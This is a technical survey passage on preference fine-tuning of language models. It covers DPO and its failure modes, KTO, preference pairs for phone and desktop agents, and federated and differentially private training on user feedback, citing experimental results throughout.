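Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced such shifts with very simple data, training small models on one request at a time with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted mainly to other spellings of "yes", which was harmless.

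They explain that similar answers give the model little to learn from. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a DPO update follows the difference between the lists for the chosen and rejected words. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one list from the other removes much of the negative meaning, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

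The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse harmful requests more reliably, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model already refused most of the time, so many of the pairs probably contained two refusals. Training made both refusals less likely and harmful answers more likely.

Later work has found the effect in other settings. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), chosen answers also become less likely on data the model hasn't trained on. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, the score of the chosen answers rose at first and then fell back to about +2, while the score of the rejected answers fell to −25. About 93% of the margin therefore came from making rejected answers less likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that the effect does more harm in mathematics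 than in most subjects, because few answers are correct and probability that leaves a correct answer will usually go to a wrong one.

The cause can be different when the same answer appears in many pairs, as a phone agent's standard actions do. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more comparisons than the model's current scores imply, and lowers it otherwise. If asking the user a question wins 60% of its comparisons but the model's scores imply 75%, training will make the agent ask less, even though asking usually wins.

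### Remedies for falling probabilities

The most common remedy adds an SFT term, which raises the loss whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely:

L = −ln σ(m) − λ × ln π(y_w)

where λ sets the strength of the addition. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, with λ = 0.5 and log-probabilities averaged per token. The chosen answers kept almost exactly their original probability, and over 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected ones. The model's other abilities fared unevenly, though. Yuan tested three tasks about company filings, with eight training runs each:

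| Task | Pairs for this task in the training data | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | No | −0.55 |
| Write a tool call | Yes | −3.52 |
| Sort a request under one of five labels | No | −30 |

In 447 of the 647 pairs, the chosen answer was around 200 words of prose. Sorting requires only a bare label, and this large difference may be why it suffered most, although three tasks are too few to establish this. Yuan didn't run a version without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show how much the term helped. The results do show that a developer who monitors only the chosen answers' probability could miss serious damage elsewhere.

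Razin and colleagues used a score called CHES to find and remove the preference pairs most likely to harm training. CHES sums the model's internal representations over the tokens of each answer and measures how closely the two sums align, relative to the size of the chosen answer's sum. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term. Measures based on shared words did not identify the harmful pairs.

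This matters for user feedback because edits produce very similar pairs. When an owner changes two cartons of milk to one, the chosen and rejected actions may differ by a single token. Not every such pair will have a high CHES score, but a developer who trains on edits should compute the scores before using all the pairs.

Pipano and colleagues changed the loss itself. Their method, SquaredPO, divides β by π(y) / π_ref(y), separately for each answer. If a chosen answer falls to half its original probability, its β doubles, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's:

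| Passes through the data | DPO, win rate | SquaredPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three with DPO, compared with only 4.21% with SquaredPO. But a win rate of 51% means that SquaredPO's summaries were hardly better than the original model's, so the table is stronger evidence that SquaredPO prevents damage than that it improves the model. Stopping DPO after one pass worked at least as well as SquaredPO.

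Dozens of DPO variants now exist, but a developer has little reason to try them all. Yuan cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs. As training proceeds, the policy's answers drift from those in the pairs, so the data contains less information about the mistakes the policy currently makes. In online DPO, the current policy writes new answers at every update, and a reward model or a program ranks them.

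In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta compared several training schedules, each starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, they took requests from WildChat, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers. In the "semi-online" schedule, the model writing the answers received the latest weights only every 100 updates for mathematics and every 10 for chat.

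| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| DPO, semi-online | 58.9% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| DPO, online | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

The fixed pairs also came from the starting model, so the difference is due to how recent the answers were. The experiments on forgetting gave a similar result for SFT, where answers the original model wrote once were much less useful than answers refreshed during training. Here, refreshing the answers occasionally worked as well as refreshing them at every update.

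The semi-online version is also the most practical for agents, because a phone agent's attempt can take minutes and other machines can generate many attempts in parallel while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding an SFT term to online training, because the chosen answers did not become much less likely even without it.

However, training on fresh answers didn't preserve the model's other abilities. After online DPO on chat requests alone, its Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on both kinds of task together gave 57.3%. On-policy data seems to limit forgetting less well when the reward comes from a reward model that favours a particular style.

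Fixed pairs did better than online DPO in *CroCo* (2026), which trained EuroLLM-9B on Danish tasks and used a separate reward model to compare answers. The average score rose by about 0.6 with fixed pairs but stayed within 0.2 of its starting value with online DPO. *CroCo* attributes this to the policy learning to exploit the reward model's errors, which it has less opportunity to do with fixed pairs. Using a separate reward model can't be the whole explanation, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used one for chat. The reward model's accuracy in the particular language or subject probably matters more.

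Fresh pairs are also harder to get from user feedback, because no user has seen the new answers and the developer again needs a reward model, a judge model or a program to judge them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) mixes existing pairs with pairs made from one batch of answers, which the current model writes before training begins. This keeps users' real choices in the data, and only the new batch needs a judge.

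### DPO and reinforcement learning

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. Later comparisons, which Lanchantin and colleagues review, found that PPO did better than DPO trained on fixed preference pairs. In their own experiments, online DPO and GRPO performed similarly. Online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval, but GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, by 54.3 to 50.4, when GPT-4o replaced an older GPT-4 as the judge.

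These results suggest that much of the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from fresh answers, and that the update rule matters less. DPO needs less memory per update because it trains on two answers to a request, while GRPO trains on a whole group. But Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly and had to adjust the optimiser to prevent it. In mathematics, the answers also became extremely short unless the researchers regularly replaced the reference model with a newer copy, which removes the fixed limit on the model's total change.

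### Length bias

People and reward models often prefer longer answers, and the DPO loss can amplify this preference. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so small changes add up over a long text. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, a 50-token answer gains 1 in total and a 500-token answer gains 10. The policy can therefore create a large margin between a long chosen answer and a short rejected one without learning much about their content.

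Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens removes this advantage. Yuan did so because the chosen prose answers were about twice as long as the rejected ones, and the model could otherwise have separated most pairs by length alone. But when Lanchantin and colleagues added an SFT term averaged per token, it tended to favour short answers. They dealt with the growing length of chat answers more simply, by choosing which saved version of the model to keep based on its length-corrected reward. Correcting for length also matters in testing, as DRIFT's results on AlpacaEval showed.

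### Single ratings without a partner

A thumbs up or down applies to one answer, and DPO needs two. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, works with single ratings. Its name comes from two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let Δ be the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, and z an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The losses are

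liked answer: 1 − σ( β × (Δ − z) )

disliked answer: 1 − σ( β × (z − Δ) )

Both losses are 0.5 before training. With β = 0.1 and z = 2, a liked answer whose log-probability has risen by 5 has a loss of 0.43, and a disliked answer whose log-probability has fallen by 3 has a loss of 0.38. If the liked answer's log-probability had instead fallen by 4, its loss would be 0.65, higher than at the start. KTO therefore directly penalises a fall in the log-probability of liked answers, which DPO does not.

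Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and that it still worked with far fewer liked answers than disliked ones. User feedback is usually unbalanced in this way. By the stricter WildChat count, each liked answer would need about 17 times the weight of a disliked one to give both sides equal influence. The model could then easily learn the quirks of those few liked answers, so a smaller weight may be safer.

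KTO doesn't solve the problem of missing ratings, so a developer should leave unrated answers out and not count them as dislikes.

### Trajectory pairs and step pairs

For an agent, the simplest pair consists of two whole attempts, or trajectories, at the same task. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to research questions online, has its fine-tuned model attempt each task several times. It pairs each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and drops any pair whose scores are equal, which leaves about 21,000 pairs. The loss is the same as for chat, with the trajectory in place of the answer. The probabilities of a website's or app's responses are the same for the policy and the reference model, so they cancel out in the ratio and do not affect the margin.

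When DPO compares whole trajectories, and a failed attempt contains nine sensible steps and one mistake, it makes all ten steps less likely. Pairs of single steps, like the one from the calendar screen in the train booking, avoid this. ByteDance trained a version of its UI-TARS agent on such pairs, each containing a mistaken action and its correction on the same screen.

Step pairs are harder to collect. Two attempts can supply a pair only at the point where they first differ, because the screens differ after that. The two actions in a pair can also be nearly identical as text, such as taps at slightly different coordinates, so likelihood displacement is a particular risk.

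### LACL-GUI

In *Beyond Success and Failure*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use whole attempts but treat them less uniformly. Their method, LACL-GUI, is related to DPO. It also raises the probability of good attempts and lowers that of bad ones, but it compares groups of fresh attempts instead of fixed pairs, and measures change from a recent version of the policy.

Among successful attempts, shorter ones get more weight. If two attempts with otherwise equal scores take 8 and 12 steps, the shorter one gets about 13% more weight. Among failed attempts, the system looks for the first screen that differs clearly from the corresponding screen in the shortest known success. An attempt that went wrong near the end gets a smaller penalty than one that went wrong at once and continued for many steps. This reduces the penalty on the valid steps that failed attempts often contain.

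An eight-billion-parameter model completed 50.0% of 222 desktop tasks after training with LACL-GUI, compared with 47.2% for GRPO and 47.3% for REAL, the method that LACL-GUI extends. On tasks where the compared models had the same outcome, successful attempts took an average of 8.19 steps with LACL-GUI and 9.13 with REAL. LACL-GUI completed only six more tasks than the other methods, and Gu and colleagues trained and tested on the same 222 tasks and reported the best version from each run, so the shorter attempts are the more convincing result. They did not compare LACL-GUI with DPO.

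### Where agents fail after SFT and after DPO

An agent's average score doesn't show whether DPO fixes the mistakes that SFT leaves behind. To check this, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR*, grouped screens by purpose, such as choosing a route or entering a starting point, and counted the failures in each group. They compared the SFT and DPO versions of the seven-billion-parameter UI-TARS this way on three Android apps.

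The SFT and DPO versions mostly failed in the same places. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the groups of screens by failures, the two versions' rankings had an average correlation of 0.913. Failures were slightly less concentrated after DPO, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.555, compared with 0.589 after SFT (0 would mean failures were spread evenly). In the maps app, the worst fifth of the groups overlapped only partly between the two versions. The route map was in the worst fifth only for the SFT version, which mostly misread the state of the map or picked the wrong target there. The screen for entering a starting point was in the worst fifth only for the DPO version, whose failures there were mostly errors such as typing the wrong place.

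This is consistent with training on step pairs, which teaches a model to choose between two given actions but may help less with writing the right text. It is only weak evidence, since it comes from one pair of models and three apps. Developers can use such a count to see which screens need more corrections.

### What makes a pair useful

Adding more preference pairs does not always improve a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how much each training pair helps a model with other pairs. They compared the direction in which each pair would push the model's weights with the direction that would most improve the model on a separate set of 3,000 pairs. They then split 5,000 training pairs into thirds and continued training on each third.

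Pairs that agreed least with the separate set made the model worse at predicting new choices. Many were probably mislabelled or ambiguous. Pairs that agreed most helped at first, but the model then became overconfident about a narrow set of cases. The middle third improved the model steadily.

Computing this exactly took ten hours for a model with one billion parameters. A substitute took five minutes. It keeps pairs that are in the middle range on two simpler measures, the model's current margin on the pair and how much the loss on it would fall if the model had also trained on the separate set. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of the same Llama-3.1-8B model before DPO:

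| Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 77.6% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4's scores | 80.6% |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 82.7% |
| 64% selected by the new method | 84.0% |
| Only the pairs that the new method dropped | 64.3% |

Most of the gain in this case came from selecting pairs with a reward model. But a pair that helped one model could harm another. A developer who keeps a store of users' choices should therefore repeat the selection for each new model, and keep the rejected pairs in case they help a later one.

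### DPO in open models

Several developers used DPO as one stage in training open models released in 2025. Meta trained Llama 4 with a light round of SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO to correct remaining problems with answer quality. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It paired answers from a large model with answers from a much smaller one, which gives a clear contrast without human labels. Hugging Face used a close variant of DPO for SmolLM3. Other developers do not use DPO. Qwen3's main models went from SFT to reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with GRPO.

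### Matching the method to the record

The choice between SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning depends mainly on what a feedback record contains and on whether anything can judge new answers:

| Feedback record | Most suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration or checked correction | SFT, with some replay | It gives a good target but no comparison |
| A choice between two answers | DPO | It is already a preference pair |
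| An edit | DPO with an SFT term | It gives both a target and a mistake, but the two may be very similar |
| A complaint without a correction | DPO on the old answer and a checked new one | The complaint identifies only the worse answer |
| A thumbs up or down | KTO, or a reward model if there are many ratings | There is no second answer |
| Stored attempts that nobody can repeat | SFT on the successes, or DPO on pairs | The agent can't produce fresh attempts |
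| A task with a program that checks the result | Reinforcement learning or online DPO | The agent can try again as often as needed |

The choice of method also depends on the amount of data. Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that a reward model is not worth training on a few hundred choices. DPO can use a small set directly, but it is at least as likely to learn the errors in the data, so I would make only one pass over it, with a fairly high β. With hundreds of thousands of choices, a reward model becomes more attractive because it can score the current policy's answers. Those fresh answers accounted for most of the difference between the methods in Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison.

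## Training on feedback that stays on users' devices

The methods described so far require the feedback records to be on the developer's servers. Some records never reach those servers because a user has refused consent or the law restricts sharing, as it often does for medical data. Federated training uses such records without collecting them. Each participant, called a client, processes its own data and sends the server only model updates or scores. Clients can be phones, or hospitals and companies with their own servers.

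### One round of federated training

The usual method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. The server chooses some of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains its copy for a few steps on its own records.
3. The client sends back the change in the model's weights.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to clients with more records, and adds the result to the model.

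Suppose three phones hold 100, 50 and 50 corrections, and their training changes one weight by +0.4, −0.2 and 0. The server changes that weight by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.15. It does the same for every other weight and starts the next round with the new model.

### What leaves the device

In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025), each client trains its copy of the model by reinforcement learning and sends an update to the whole model to a server, which averages the clients' updates. Each client's reward is the ordinary task reward plus λ times the feedback from its own user. A higher λ makes each client's copy fit its user better but, in the paper's analysis, lowers average performance on the ordinary reward.

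They tested this with simulated feedback. In one experiment, ten clients each held one person's film ratings and learned to predict which films that person would rate highly. A simple rule generated the feedback by comparing predictions with the real ratings. Average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% in five rounds, but the benefit was uneven. The correlation between the model's ranking of films and the person's own ranking was between 0.06 and 0.61, depending on the client. In the other experiment, five clients trained GPT-2 to control the sentiment of film reviews, with a sentiment classifier giving the feedback instead of people. This worked about as well as training on pooled data, but the experiment was run only once.

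GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, a full update is about 14 GB. An adapter with 20 million parameters is about 40 MB. The table adds the upload time at 60 megabits per second, the Wi-Fi speed in Yang and colleagues' experiments with Fed MobiLLM:

| What the client sends | Size per round | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| Update to all 7 billion weights | 14 GB | 31 minutes |
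| Update to a 20-million-parameter adapter | 40 MB | 5 seconds |
| Scores for 1,000 answers | 2 kB | Under a second |

Over 80 rounds, a client would upload more than a terabyte if it sent full updates, or about 3.2 GB if it sent adapter updates. It would also have to download the new weights each round.

An adapter reduces the traffic, but training one still takes more memory than most phones have. The server therefore has to do most of the training for a large global model.

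In Fed MobiLLM, the phone runs its data once through a frozen local model, then uploads some of the intermediate activations and the difference between the model's prediction and the right answer. The server uses these to train a small side network, which the phone later downloads. Compared with other federated methods, this reduced computation on the devices by at least 95.2% and communication by at least 93.2%. However, the tests used standard language-understanding tasks, mostly classification, and no preference data. The server also stores activations computed from each person's text, which may reveal more than an averaged update would.

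Another option is to train only a selector on the devices. A selector is a small model that predicts which of two answers the user would prefer. The server then generates answers to public prompts, uses the selector to choose between them, and trains the large model on the resulting pairs with DPO. FedBiscuit, a 2024 method, does this by grouping clients with similar preferences, training a selector for each group, and combining the selectors' votes on every pair.

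Clients can also send only scores. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), the server sends its model's answers to groups of users. Each group scores them with its own reward model and returns the scores, which the server combines into one reward for PPO. Before this, the groups exchange model updates to train their reward models together. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which deals with models for images and text, avoids that exchange by keeping each client's reward model private. The clients jointly train only a routing network, which sends each question to the reward model best suited to it.

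### When users disagree

Averaging the phones' updates works well when users have similar preferences. If half the users prefer answer A and the other half prefer B, their phones' updates largely cancel, and the averaged model learns little about either preference.

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, created a sharp disagreement of this kind. Half of their simulated clients had only comparisons about which answer was more helpful, and the other half had only comparisons about which was less harmful. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained Gemma-2B model's answers to those of a frozen baseline model:

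| Method | 10 clients: helpful | 10 clients: harmless | 100 clients: helpful | 100 clients: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated DPO | 52.3% | 83.1% | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| FedBiscuit | 51.7% | 82.5% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| Their method | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

With 100 clients, federated DPO produced a model that was less helpful than the baseline, partly because each client has less data when there are more clients. But even with ten clients, FedBiscuit barely improved helpfulness. In a test with a smaller model, FedBiscuit's win rate on helpfulness was only 51.2%, even though 80% of clients wanted helpfulness.

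Koo and colleagues' own method represents each client's preferences as a short list of numbers inferred from the client's choices. Both the selector and the final model receive this list as an extra input, so the model can adapt its answers to each user. The method also worked for clients that had not taken part in training, with win rates of 63% on helpfulness and 91% on harmlessness.

The lists add only 256 bytes per client to each round, but they summarize a person's preferences, and the server passes them on to other clients. The researchers also set the method to look for two kinds of preference, which matched how they had divided the data. Real users' preferences would be harder to separate.

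### Distributed DPO

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, analyses how disagreement and other features of federated training affect DPO. Each client takes several steps on the DPO loss with its own preference pairs, and the server averages the resulting models. Jiang proves a limit on the average squared gradient during training, which approaches zero as the model settles. Without its constants, the limit is

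1/(ηER) + ηζ²/S + η²Eκ² + η²E²ζ²/S

Here η is the learning rate, E the number of local steps per round, R the number of rounds, and S the number of clients in each round. ζ² measures the random noise in the gradients. κ² is the average squared difference between one client's gradient and the overall gradient, which measures how much the clients disagree.

Taking more local steps makes the first term smaller, because the model trains more between exchanges, but it makes the third term larger, because each client has more time to move towards its own users' preferences. With made-up constants, if these two terms are 1/E and 0.04E, where E is the number of local steps, their sum is 1.04 with one step, 0.40 with five, and 1.04 again with 25.

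At a fixed learning rate, extra rounds can't remove the disagreement term. A lower learning rate shrinks the term but slows training. Even a fully converged model is only a good compromise on the average loss, and it may suit some users badly.

Phones also go offline, so a client may start from an old version of the model. Jiang adds a penalty for updates that are up to q rounds out of date. The penalty is proportional to q and to how far the model moves in each round.

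The proof assumes a simplified model in which each possible action has a fixed list of features, and training changes only how much each feature counts, whereas a language model also learns the features. Jiang expects the general conclusions to carry over to language models, and tested them on DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. Five clients had 120 preference pairs each and trained for 80 rounds.

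The final gap, which measures how far training was from settling, fell from about 0.87 with one local step per round to 0.10 with three and 0.04 with six. It also fell from 0.56 to 0.10 when all five clients, rather than one, took part in each round. Stale models slowed training. The gap stopped falling at about 0.70 when updates could be two rounds old, compared with 0.30 when they were current.

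More local steps helped throughout the experiment, which never reached the point where disagreement made them harmful. With a learning rate of 0.0001, η² is 0.00000001, which made the disagreement term negligible. The measurements track training progress, so they don't show whether anyone would prefer the resulting model's answers.

### Shared and private weights

If a single shared model suits no client well, each client can keep part of the model private. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026), each client has a copy of the shared model and a private adapter. The client trains both on its own preference pairs but uploads only the change to the shared model. The adapter is meant to learn what is particular to that client, so that clients' updates to the shared model conflict less.

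This replaces κ² in the bound on the gradient with a smaller number, the disagreement that the adapters don't remove. It also adds an error term, because an adapter trained for only a few steps hasn't fully adjusted to its client. A larger adapter can remove more disagreement but takes longer to train. The method therefore helps only when it reduces the disagreement term by more than the error it adds.

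The private adapter doesn't reduce network traffic, because clients still upload changes to every weight of the shared model. For the 7-billion-parameter example, that would be 14 GB per round. Clients also need enough memory to train all those weights. Freezing the shared model and exchanging one adapter while keeping another private would require far less traffic and memory, but the proof does not cover that arrangement.

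Jiang and Sarkar used the same small model and the same number of clients and pairs as the earlier work. Disagreement between the clients' gradients fell by 85–90% during training, though some of that drop would have happened without adapters. The private adapters brought the gradient closer to zero than plain federated DPO did. Both methods predicted clients' choices with about 80% accuracy, but the researchers measured this on the pairs they had trained on, so any benefit to users is still unproven.

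Models can also be personalised after the shared training. According to *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026), averaging the models that clients trained on their own preferences gives a strong starting point for adapting a model to each client. An averaged model can therefore be useful even if it performs poorly without further adaptation.

*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) groups clients by which goals, such as helpfulness or honesty, the model currently serves worst for them. Each group trains a shared starting point, which each client then adapts with 20 examples of its own. In a preliminary test with 15 clients, a jointly trained starting point scored 12.6% higher than training alone on a measure of how well the models covered different trade-offs between goals.

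### Combining conflicting scores

When clients send scores, the server needs a rule for turning them into one reward, and the rule decides whose preferences count. Suppose two groups score two answers. Answer A gets 1 from the first group and 0 from the second, while answer B gets 0.4 from both:

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | A |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.4 | B |
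| Maximum | 1 | 0.4 | A |
| Adaptive, groups equally well served so far | 0.28 | 0.20 | A |
| Adaptive, second group worse served so far | 0.06 | 0.21 | B |

Using the average can leave one group with a bad result if the other gains enough, and switching to the minimum protects the worse-off group but doesn't account for how much everyone else gains.

Srewa and colleagues propose the adaptive rule as a middle course. When the groups' scores are similar, it takes the plain average. Otherwise, the reward is

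ln( average over groups of exp(α × score) )

where α is a weight for each group that rises when the model has served that group badly in the past. In the last row of the table, the groups' past scores are 0.7 and 0.5, which gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88. The second group's dislike of answer A now matters much more than the first group's enthusiasm for it.

They compared the rules on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. Each country was one client. In one task, the model had to rank the possible answers as people in a typical group would. A ranking earned points for every answer in the right place, with more points for the top places, and a perfect ranking scored 1. When training used this score as the reward, the results were:

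| Rule | Average score | Score for the worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Adaptive weighting gave the best average score, but plain averaging gave the best score for the worst-served country. Srewa and colleagues credit their adaptive weighting rule with the best worst-country score, but the figure they quote for it, 0.61, is the average score in their table.

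The minimum rule did worst for the country it is meant to protect, possibly because it uses the lowest score on each question separately, and that score can come from a different country each time. The differences between the rules are also small, and the researchers give no margins of error. They acknowledge that these surveys may contain less conflict than other data, where the rules might differ more.

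In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) tested a later version of the method on three families of models. They report scores for the worst-served group up to 28% higher than with plain averaging.

### What an update can reveal

Keeping records on a device doesn't guarantee that nobody can learn about them, because the updates depend on the records. The simplest example is a reward model that scores an answer by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. If a client takes one training step on one preference pair, the change in the weights is

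η × σ(−m) × (features of the chosen answer − features of the rejected answer)

where m is the current difference between the two scores. The update is simply a multiple of the difference between the answers. If the server has a list of possible pairs, it can look for the one that matches. More pairs and more steps blur the picture, and large models are harder to analyse, but neither provides a guarantee.

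Scores can also reveal private information. If each client were one person, the server could read that person's political views directly from their scores. The risk is small when each client represents a country, because a country's average opinion on a political question is hardly private.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates by letting the server see only their sum. Suppose two phones have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on a random number, 100. The first adds it and sends 103, and the second subtracts it and sends −95. Neither number means much by itself, but they add up to 8, the correct total. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes Google using secure aggregation for its phone keyboard. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from inspecting a suspicious client's update, which makes malicious participants harder to catch.

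The total can still contain information about one person, especially if only a few clients take part. The finished model can too, so limiting this risk requires another method.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

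P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε × P( M(D′) ∈ S ) + δ

With δ close to zero, this means one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about e^ε. For ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7, so a result with a 1% chance without someone's record has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. δ is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails.

In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu calls ε = 1 a strong privacy guarantee and ε = 10 a reasonable one. But ε = 10 allows one user's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000, so by itself it is a weak guarantee. This is a worst-case limit, and real attackers may learn much less.

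The definition also depends on what counts as one record. If a record is a single preference pair, a person who contributed 50 pairs has much weaker protection than the stated ε implies.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping the size of each contribution and adding random noise to the total. The noise affects the average less when more people take part. If the noise added to the total has a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 phones and 0.001 with 10,000. A developer with few participants therefore has to accept either weaker privacy or a worse model.

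### Private synthetic preference data

Developers can add noise when they create a new dataset instead of when they train the final model. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) turn each private preference pair into a list of numbers that represents the difference between its two answers. They then use differentially private methods to shorten these lists, sort them into five groups of similar preferences, and train a small reward model for each group.

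They then take public prompts and have a language model write five answers to each. For each prompt, they pick one of the reward models at random to score the answers, with the models of larger groups more likely to be picked. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a synthetic preference pair, unless their scores are too close. Developers can train any number of models on these pairs without weakening the guarantee.

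The table shows results for a 2.8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each figure is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the answer that people had preferred in the test data:

| Dataset | Real pairs, no noise | Real pairs, ε = 1 | Synthetic pairs, no noise | Synthetic pairs, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (questions) | 8.2% | 6.0% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
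| Anthropic-HH (questions) | 38.7% | 36.3% | 57.5% | 56.0% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 64.5% | 62.2% | 72.2% | 68.1% |

With synthetic pairs, privacy at ε = 1 lowered performance by 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. At ε = 0.5, the total loss was 2.5 to 4.7 points. Adding noise to training on the real pairs lowered performance about as much at ε = 1, so synthetic data did not clearly reduce the loss from privacy.

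The synthetic pairs gave better results than the real ones, even when no noise was added to the real ones. This is largely because a capable language model wrote the answers, and the model being trained could imitate them. The advantage disappeared when Llama-3-8B trained on answers from its own instruction-tuned version. At ε = 4, its win rate was 42.3%, compared with 45.8% for real pairs. Answers from a Qwen model raised the win rate to 60.3%. Gao and Yang report that synthetic pairs also did better when both methods used the same prompts or the same model to write answers, so the quality of the writing probably doesn't fully explain the advantage.

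The researchers also tried to work out from the finished models which private pairs had been in the training data. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, this attack scored 70 against a Qwen model trained on real pairs at ε = 4. It scored about 51 against the same model trained on synthetic pairs, whether or not those pairs were made with noise. Against this attack, replacing the real text seems to have mattered more than adding noise.

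This method requires the private pairs to be collected in one place, so the developer has people's data. It protects them only from those who use or attack the finished model. To protect them from the developer as well, the private steps would have to run on their devices.

### What companies have deployed on phones

Google has used federated training in its phone keyboard, Gboard. Xu dates the first trial to 2017 and the first formal privacy guarantees to 2022. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* reports that by 2023, Google had trained and deployed more than fifteen Gboard language models with federated learning and differential privacy. These are small models for tasks such as predicting the next word. They learn from what people type, so they don't need ratings or comparisons.

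Google uses federated learning to train the small models behind its keyboard's completion and prediction features, according to Google Research's *Synthetic and federated*. It uses synthetic data to help adapt the large models behind the keyboard's advanced proofreading feature.

Synthetic text can also help the small models before they learn from users. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes using large models to write text resembling what people type on phones. Small models first trained on this text were 19.0% and 22.8% more accurate at predicting the next word than a model first trained on a standard public dataset. These are relative gains, so an accuracy of 10% would become about 12%.

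Apple compares synthetic data with real data on the devices of users who have agreed to share device analytics, and uses differential privacy to learn only overall trends, MacRumors reports. It has used synthetic data to improve text generation for email in test versions of its software, and planned to use it for email summaries too.

These deployments show that private training works at scale for small models, and that companies can use private data on phones to guide how they generate synthetic data. None of them used federated preference training on a large model. A company could be doing that without having published it, but the public evidence described here comes from simulated clients and models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer.

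## Testing an updated model and releasing it

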